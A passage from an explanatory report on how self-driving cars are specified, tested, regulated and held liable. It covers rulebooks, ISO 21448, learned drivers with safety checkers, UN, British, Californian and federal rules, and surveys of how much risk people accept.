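A formula for keeping cars apart does not determine which path a car should take when two sensible rules favour different ones. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule gives every possible path a score for how badly the path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speeding rule, for example, can count how long the car is over the limit and by how much, so a car that has to speed does so as little as possible.

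A rulebook ranks these rules. In the simplest version, the software compares paths by the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Suppose a vehicle has stopped in the lane, and the self-driving car has four paths that avoid a collision.

| Path | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the vehicle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Short |
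| Cross the line and leave enough room | 0 | 0 | 1 | Long |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

If the top rule is not to stay blocked, the car will not wait. If the next rule is to leave enough room, it will not squeeze past either. Both remaining paths cross the line, so the car takes the shorter one. If staying in the lane ranks above leaving room, the car squeezes past instead. Censi and colleagues produced both behaviours in their planning software by swapping the order of those two rules.

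The ranking also determines when a car gets stuck. If the lane is too narrow to pass a stopped vehicle without crossing the line, and engineers have ranked staying in the lane above getting past, the car waits until the vehicle moves.

In another of their experiments, the car could not avoid a crash. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

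Engineers can inspect such a ranking and argue about it, which is the method's main advantage. But they still have to think of the cases where the order is wrong. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones partly because their software weighted avoiding other hazards too heavily. A written ranking would have made that priority easier to see, but engineers might still not have recognised it as a mistake.

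Strict ranking can also give silly results, because a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. A car might cross a solid line to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Engineers can avoid this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their scores, but then they have to choose how much each score counts.

NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. They thought public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle the most important priorities.

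A rulebook guarantees only that the car picks the best-ranked path among those it considers, and only if its predictions are right. The software still has to work out whether the vehicle ahead has parked or is waiting at a red light. If it wrongly decides that the vehicle has parked, the car may overtake a queue of waiting traffic while following all its rules.

### Hazards without a malfunction

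An older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by hardware failures or software bugs, but a car with neither can still make a dangerous decision. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification or inadequate performance. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian is an example of such a hazard, because it pulled over as its engineers had programmed it to.

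Developers who use the standard look for "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness, such as low sun that washes out a camera image. They can then improve the design or restrict the operating conditions. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that a developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is low enough.

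Developers can catalogue known scenarios and test each one on a track or in simulation, but the catalogue soon becomes very large. If a scene is described by ten features, such as the weather, the road layout and the position of the nearest cyclist, and each can take five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations. The catalogue would still omit hazards involving features nobody thought to include, such as a fire hose lying across the road.

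Passing the tests does not prove that the car can handle similar scenes either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to a machine-learning system that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Waymo's early fixes for freeway closures had the same weakness.

Unknown scenarios are harder, because developers cannot test a car on a situation that nobody has imagined. They can, however, estimate how often new situations turn up. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and 200 are of a kind seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind at about 200 in 10,000, or 2%. But the estimate does not measure how dangerous the new event will be, and it changes if developers sort the events into broader or narrower kinds.

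ISO 21448 gives developers a disciplined way to search for gaps, but it does not require them to eliminate unknown hazards. The contents list in ISO (2022) includes evaluating the remaining risk, recommending whether to release the system, and monitoring it once it is in use. People still have to judge when the remaining risk is low enough.

Simulation helps with the search, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that it can establish whether the software is safe. A simulator may accurately predict how people react to one version of the software, but a new version might, once in 100 million times, make an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator will miss this problem if nobody has modelled how people react to that move.

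### Cars that learn to drive from examples

Several companies have given up trying to write most of the rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its older code with a network that it trains end to end. The computer compares the network's output with the desired driving and adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error, including the part that processes camera images.

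Wayve, a British company, also trains one network for the whole driving task. It began offering rides through Uber in London in September 2026 (Wayve, 2026), with a person supervising. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human on board. Mercedes-Benz plans to put Wayve's system in its cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026).

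Waymo trains its software end to end too, but keeps it in three parts. The first quickly locates objects from camera, lidar and radar data. The second, a slower model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. The third combines their outputs, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. This division makes testing easier, because engineers can check whether the first part found every pedestrian before they check whether the car chose a good path.

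Mistakes are harder to trace in a network that turns camera images directly into steering. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo benefits from this argument because strict standards favour a company with a long head start. It also says the debate remains open.

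### Checking a learned driver

A network's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, not from written rules such as "stop for a school bus". A mathematical proof could in principle still cover everything the network might do, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public research offers better test scores instead of formal guarantees. Part of the difficulty is the old problem of specification. To prove that a network never drives at a pedestrian, researchers would first have to define mathematically which possible camera images contain a pedestrian.

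Developers therefore often let the network propose a path and have separate software check the path before the car follows it. If the path would leave too short a gap, for example, the checker can reject it and make the car brake. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks on its learned driving model, Alpamayo. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

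Such a checker can catch many bad plans, but not all of them. Waymo described its checking layer in December 2025, yet its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. A path between two cones may involve no collision and no impossible turn, so the checker can reject the path only if it recognises that the lane is closed, which the cars sometimes failed to do. Waymo's checker also uses AI, so engineers have to test it as well as the planner.

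A checker that intervenes too often creates its own danger. Uber had tried to avoid this by delaying its car's emergency braking. Stopping is also the wrong response in some places, such as on a railway crossing.

Recent research tries to improve these checks in several ways:

- *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies them earlier, to commands such as which area to enter, and switches to a backup controller if a command is unsafe.
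- *EvoEye* (2026) searches for dangerous scenarios that the current checker misses, then uses them to update it.
- *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) deals with driving models that write out their reasoning, and checks whether the planned path matches it. This would catch a model that writes "wait for the cyclist" and then plans to overtake, but not one whose reasoning and path are both wrong.
- *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies mathematical verification to one component of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and adds checks while it runs.

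The Autoware work shows that formal proof still has a narrow scope in practice. Researchers can verify a small component with a clearly defined task, but the hardest questions are about what the car sees and how it should respond.

Waymo also tests its driving software in a simulator, and a separate AI "critic" looks for bad driving both there and on the road. This lets Waymo examine far more driving than people could watch. But it builds the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a police officer's gesture, the simulator may portray the scene wrongly and the critic may approve the wrong response. Waymo cited police hand signals in August 2026 as a case where its slower model helps, three months before its recall over such signals.

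### Strict rules or learned judgement

A car that follows strict rules is predictable, and outsiders can read the rules. But strict rules can also make the car too cautious to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust. In dense traffic it might never find a gap, and it would hold up everyone behind it. Looser rules would keep it moving but make it rely more on other drivers to react well. A car that follows strict rules will also stop at a red light when an officer is waving cars through, unless someone has written an exception for that case.

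A learned driver can often cope with such exceptions because it has trained on similar scenes. But its developers can only find out how it drives by watching it on the road or in simulation. If it gets around 1,000 stopped trucks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate could also change after the next software update, or if trucks stop in unusual places.

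## How regulators judge a driver they cannot fully specify

Governments have traditionally regulated cars and drivers separately. They judge the car by measurement. Under American standards, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h (62 mph) must stop within 70 metres, and in a frontal crash test the force on each thigh of an average-sized male dummy must not exceed 10 kilonewtons. American manufacturers certify that their own models pass. In Europe, a national authority must approve each model before anyone can sell it.

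Human drivers take a written exam and a short road test. Half an hour of driving covers very few situations, but examiners can rely on what they know about people. Someone who copes with a busy junction will almost certainly understand a police officer's raised hand, even if no officer appears during the test. If the new driver later breaks the law, courts can impose fines or take the licence away.

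An automated driving system (ADS) is part of the car, but it does the driver's job. Brake and crash tests do not measure its judgement, and a short road test is weak evidence of it because software can handle a junction perfectly and still misread a hand signal. A brake test stays valid while the brakes stay the same, but a software update can change how an ADS drives. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, was introduced by an update to cars that were already carrying passengers.

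Some vehicle standards also assume a human driver. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the federal brake standard requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. In October it proposed other equipment rules for such vehicles, as Carter reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026). These changes would make it easier to sell a car without a pedal, but they would not require a test of whether its software brakes at the right moment.

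### Safety cases

Instead of a fixed test, regulators can use the company's own safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A company might claim that its cars are safe around school buses, then divide that into smaller claims: the software recognises the bus and its signals, the car stays stopped until the signals are off, and remote staff cannot release it by mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as detection rates or simulated encounters. The wrong answer from a remote worker in Austin in January 2026 would have disproved the third claim, even if the evidence for the other two was good.

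UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for monitoring after release to detect false claims. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

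Waymo's safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company judges each software release against several criteria, including predicted collisions and compliance with traffic law, so a low crash rate alone is not meant to suffice. But "unreasonable" has no numerical definition. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by what society considers morally unacceptable in the circumstances, so the company has to decide what society would accept.

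Safety cases can also fail because the people writing them already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. A company whose self-driving cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles safely could make the same mistake.

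An independent reviewer can help if they see enough of the evidence. California requires companies to describe their safety case and may consult outside experts about it, but companies don't have to submit all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this on the grounds that the evidence may be very long and technical. It also acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems, so companies have to state which standards and methods they used.

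### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

The Act also requires a vehicle to drive legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a company cannot justify frequent offences by having few crashes. Each authorised vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives, and regulators can demand changes, fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from regulators can be a crime. If Cruise's 2023 crash had happened under this system, investigators could have pursued both the dragging and the incomplete disclosure under one law.

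The British government has aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilot passenger services before then.

Deciding what a careful and competent driver would do is difficult. Britain addressed this in a May 2026 proposal on international rules that use a similar standard. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with the behaviour expected of a good driver.

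The two methods can give different results. The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica would pass the first comparison by the company's figures, but it might fail the second if a good driver would have approached more slowly.

### The UN rules, Europe and China

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, which share most of their content. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* says the draft's central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and credible tests, including simulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must keep monitoring and reporting performance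 once cars are on the road.

The rules rely on these methods more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This lets the rules cover very different designs. But two national authorities could reach different decisions on similar safety cases, and because one authority's approval is valid in other countries in much of the world, a manufacturer could look for the most lenient authority. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are the beginning of a framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

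One of the two, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The EU already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

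The other set, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Members of the group must still write it into national law. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions. Chinese cities also decide where driverless taxis may run, so a company needs local permission as well as a vehicle that meets national rules.

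### California's permits

California grants companies permission in stages. They must test with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, before they can apply to deploy the cars commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

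Fifty thousand miles of driving can expose frequent faults but provides almost no evidence about injuries. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have an 83% chance of finishing a stage without an injury crash. At five times that rate, it would still have a 39% chance.

The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and the company's other assurances. Under the California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company certifies that its cars obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. The company has to decide when that exception applies.

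The DMV must also be satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits what Cruise's car did to a woman another driver had already hit. The law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV broad discretion.

A deployment permit has no expiry date, but a company has to apply again, usually after another 25,000 miles of testing, before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or makes certain other changes. New software that changes none of these things does not require a new application, so the update that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault would not have needed approval even under the 2026 rules. European approval is stricter on this point because an existing UN regulation on software updates requires manufacturers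 to contact the approval authority if an update could affect something it has approved.

### Duties towards police and firefighters

California is more specific about emergencies because driverless cars had already failed in cities during them. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The California State Assembly paper reports that dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

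Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a two-way voice device on the car. Officials can also declare an electronic no-go area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

These duties are easy to check, and a 53-minute wait would clearly break them. But the two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the cars may take longer to leave. In a large power cut, a car waiting for remote staff to confirm that a junction is safe may not be able to follow the instruction at all.

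Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly paper, the notice carries no set penalty, unlike a human driver's traffic ticket. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car, and the DMV then depends on the company to report its own offence. The DMV can still use the notices to demand data and build a case for restricting the company's permit.

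Some rules for human drivers now apply to remote assistants, who may be far from the car. They must hold a driving licence, though the DMV accepts foreign ones. A licence shows that someone knows how to drive, but judging a school bus's signals from a camera image is a somewhat different skill.

### Restrictions and suspensions

In August 2023, after Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine, the DMV let Cruise keep its permit but persuaded it to halve its fleet. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to cut its fleet or require a person on board. It can also restrict operating conditions, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways.

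The choice between restriction and suspension affects safety too. Waymo's remote assistance figures imply about 32 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 17 million of them with riders. If the DMV had suspended the service for those three months and every rider had gone the same distance in a human-driven car, there would have been about 40 more injury crashes, based on Waymo's published crash rates. The number would be smaller if some riders took a bus or if the human benchmark is too high. A ban on driving past schools at opening and closing times would add far fewer injury crashes than a suspension.

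The DMV may also suspend any vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving software, which could mean a company's entire fleet in the state. This makes a recall more serious, but it could also make companies slower to call a problem a defect.

### Federal standards and recalls

The federal government has no driving test for automated driving systems (ADS). Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted in June that NHTSA had not yet proposed substantive performance standards for these systems. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have accepted outside assessment and given the agency more data.

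NHTSA plans to identify the "behavioral competencies" a driverless car must have, with tests to measure them. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

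The emphasis on certainty comes from American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know what counts as a pass. The UN rules are hard to fit into this system because they rely on safety cases, and someone has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is good enough. NHTSA asked for comments on that kind of conflict in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Fixed tests fit the American system better, but developers can tune software to pass them.

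Until regulators adopt new standards, a company whose car lacks required controls can seek an exemption, normally for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. A 2026 House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require a safety case. National rules would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state, but they could override stricter state rules.

For now, NHTSA's main power over bad driving is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the company refuses. Fines for a series of violations can exceed $100 million. The agency can use recalls without a complete list of good behaviour, since it can treat an unforeseen failure as a defect. But somebody has to notice the failure on the road first, and NHTSA does not approve the software remedy before the company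 installs it.

### Judging a fleet that crashes less but passes school buses

Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but sometimes drives past stopped school buses. The table shows how each approach would probably treat it.

| Approach | Before anyone knows about the fault | Once the fault is known |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional vehicle standards | Passes, because they do not test driving decisions | Still passes |
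| A limit on injury crashes alone | Passes | Still passes |
| Safety case | Passes unless the company or a reviewer finds the fault | Fails until the company has new evidence |
| Britain's Act | Passes if the expected risk of offences is low enough | The regulator can demand a fix, fine the company or suspend its authorisation |
| California's permits | Passes if the application satisfies the DMV | The DMV can restrict or suspend the cars |
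| Federal recalls | No check before release | The company must fix the cars but can often keep them on the road |
| A specific test with school buses | Fails only if the test triggers the fault | Fails if the regulator adds the case that triggers it |

The British row needs a slightly different example, because drivers in Britain have no general duty to stop for school buses but must stop for a school crossing patrol's sign.

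Almost every approach would let the fleet onto the road at first. A school-bus test might keep it off, but could miss an occasional fault. If the software wrongly drives on in one encounter out of 50, ten test runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 runs, and even those would miss a fault that depended on a road layout missing from the test track.

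The approaches differ more after the fault appears. A regulator that relies on a limit on injury crashes has no reason to act until a child is hurt, and may not have one even then. California and Britain can act on the violation itself.

### Outcomes or minimum duties

Supporters of outcome-based rules would regulate what matters most, how many people get hurt, and let companies use any sensors or software that achieved the result. Detailed rules also become outdated. Shete (2026), in *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*, calls the brake pedal requirement a 31-year-old assumption. A rule about how a driverless car should pass a stopped truck might become just as outdated and could prevent a safer manoeuvre.

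Safety outcomes take a long time to measure. A new company has no driverless crash record when it asks to start, and an established company's record comes partly from old software. Total injuries also may not show who bears the risk. A fleet could prevent many injuries to car passengers while adding a few among children getting off buses.

Minimum duties allow a regulator to act before anyone is hurt. They also protect people who rely on drivers to follow them. A child crosses in front of a school bus because she has learned that traffic will stop, and a car that usually stops may be more dangerous to her than one she knows to avoid. NHTSA took a similar position on emergencies in July 2026. It described a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews as a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

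No list of duties can be complete, though, and a badly chosen duty can do harm. A rule that a car must never block a fire engine could make it move with a person underneath. Duties work best where the correct behaviour is clear and a violation is easy to recognise, as with stopping for a school bus's stop arm or answering a phone call within 30 seconds. They work less well for choosing a speed beside parked cars.

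Regulators can insist on both kinds of rule, because fixing a car's behaviour around buses rarely requires making it worse at avoiding other crashes. The rules conflict when the company has no fix and the only way to prevent violations is to remove the cars from streets where they otherwise prevent injuries. A narrow restriction then usually gives up less safety than a full suspension.

California has also begun to collect the data that outcome rules would need. Companies with deployment permits must report their mileage every quarter, along with their crashes and immobilised cars. The state's requirement will continue even if the federal government ends its crash-reporting order. The DMV could then still compare companies within California, but it could not compare their California fleets with their fleets in other states.

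### Who is liable when nobody is driving

In an ordinary crash, the victim usually claims against a careless driver, whose insurer pays. A company such as Waymo owns the car, runs the service and supplies the driving software, so an injured person knows whom to sue, but the legal argument can be much harder. A lawyer may need only a witness who saw a red light to show that a person drove carelessly, but showing that software has a defective design may require engineers, internal records and proof that a better design was possible.

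Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose a simpler approach, in which courts would hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make its manufacturer responsible for any breach. A victim would then have to show that the car drove badly, but would not have to find the fault in its code.

Initial compensation is even simpler in Britain, where a 2018 law requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to pay the victim, after which it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the EU, new product liability rules for goods sold from 9 December 2026 expressly cover software, including updates that the manufacturer controls. Courts there can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

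When a human supervises the car, it is less clear who is responsible for a crash. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation, although Uber had built a delay into the car's braking and stopped putting a second operator in the car. If the law holds only the operator responsible, the company has less reason to fix conditions that make human mistakes likely.

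Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the biggest obstacle to wider use of self-driving cars is a legal industry that profits from crash injuries. Large damages could discourage a company from deploying self-driving cars even if they are safer than human drivers. But liability also rewards safe driving, because a company whose cars injure fewer people pays less in damages.

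California requires companies to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Alphabet could pay far more, but a small company might not be able to if one software fault injured many people on the same day. Lawsuits also do little about a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, because there is normally no injured person to sue.

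## How safe people say is safe enough, and the ethics behind it

Laws that require an "acceptable" or "reasonable" level of risk do not specify who must find it acceptable. Surveys suggest that most people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, and polls show that few Americans think they are.

### The risk people say they would tolerate

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half answered questions about human-driven cars and the rest about self-driving ones. Respondents rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers calculated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept the risk.

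Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio (*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*). The table gives the yearly risk of death that half of each group would accept.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk from human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Acceptable risk from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
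| Actual risk on the country's roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the actual risk was about 8 times what half the Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times what half the Chinese would. People in both countries use the roads anyway, so their answers are a poor guide to the risks they tolerate in practice. The ratio between the risks accepted for the two kinds of car is probably more reliable, because both groups answered the same questions. That ratio is relative to the risk respondents would accept from human drivers, which is lower than the current risk, so Insurance Journal (2018) was not quite right to report it as a cut of 75% to 80% in current road deaths. The samples were also unrepresentative, because interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls.

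For injuries, the required ratio was lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which meets both standards. The less favourable estimate of 69% would make them 3.2 times as safe, which meets only the Chinese one. Waymo's record on deaths is still too short to test against either country's standard.

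In a separate experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car that was exactly as safe as the average driver. They rated the risk of the human-driven ride more acceptable, at 5.4 versus 4.7 on a ten-point scale. Lower trust in the self-driving car, but not greater fear of it, statistically accounted for the difference. Korean students who read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver found its risk as acceptable as the human driver's, though they still felt more fear and dread about it.

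### Why people demand more of machines

Many people also compare self-driving cars with their own driving, which they rate very highly. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, while Goodall's estimate for careful drivers implies a reduction of about a third.

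People who answer above zero may be right, because if a few terrible drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than the average. But in a second survey, of 896 Americans, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, when the typical driver can be safer than only about half.

People who rated themselves highly also demanded more from a self-driving car. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's model supports putting the cars on sale. People also showed what psychologists call "algorithm aversion", being more willing to ride with a human driver than with an equally safe machine, except at the lowest safety levels.

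Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would lower the level of safety they demand. They told half of 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves, which lowered the average rating participants gave their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. The participants who were told this demanded less of human taxi drivers, but no less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation for people's high demands, even though the two go together.

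All these answers concern hypothetical rides, so they may be weak evidence. Still, an 82% reduction in crashes would exceed even the 66% that the median respondent claimed.

### Blame for the same mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some stories a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other ready to intervene. When only one made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. When both failed to act, they blamed the machine less than the human. The machine's average blame score was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

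Uber's crash in Tempe followed the second pattern, and prosecutors charged only the operator. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when there is a human to blame.

The bias seems to reverse when nobody is at the wheel. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 515 people across two experiments stories about a mistake by either a human driver or an automated car. Overall, participants blamed the machine somewhat more for the same mistake. They did so even in unfamiliar situations that they thought were harder for a machine, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

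Professional training does not seem to remove the bias. Rachlinski and Wistrich found that 967 American trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an identical accident, and treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them. If juries and judges do the same in real cases, a company could pay more per crash than human drivers do, offsetting some of what it saves by crashing less.

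### Polls in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would feel riding in one, and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all". Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults. Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not.

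A ride may well reassure people, but these surveys cannot show that it does, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. In the second survey, about 25% of all adults were comfortable riding alone, but only 7% had ever ridden. Adults who had ridden and were comfortable made up about 5% of the total, and all of them could have felt that way before their first trip. Researchers could test the effect of a ride by offering free rides to a random group and questioning everyone before and after.

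Researchers ask people how risky driverless cars are more often than they ask how risky human drivers are, as *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans about both in May 2026.

| Which is safer now? | Human-driven car | Driverless car | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in, with an average person driving | 65% | 7% | 27% |
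| To ride in, with you driving | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| To meet at a pedestrian crossing, with an average person driving | 61% | 11% | 27% |

These beliefs conflict with Waymo's record, though the questions were about driverless cars in general, so some respondents may have had another company in mind. Living where the cars operate does not seem to be enough to change people's minds. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents considered the cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. However, 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft.

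Trust in self-driving cars has not grown steadily as more of them have come into use. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of Americans who would trust one was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book. The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise from 2024 could be chance. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains increased. In Britain, where driverless taxis have yet to open to the public, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of people were uneasy about self-driving cars, the highest share of any country in the study.

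### Whether fewer injuries are enough

The simplest argument for deployment is that governments should allow the cars because they injure fewer people than human drivers would. It assumes that every injury counts equally, whoever suffers it and however it happens, and that nobody has a right that outweighs the reduction in injuries.

In a *New York Times* essay in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued on public-health grounds that Waymo's results were strong enough to justify expanding driverless cars quickly. He compared the situation to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep withholding it from the other patients.

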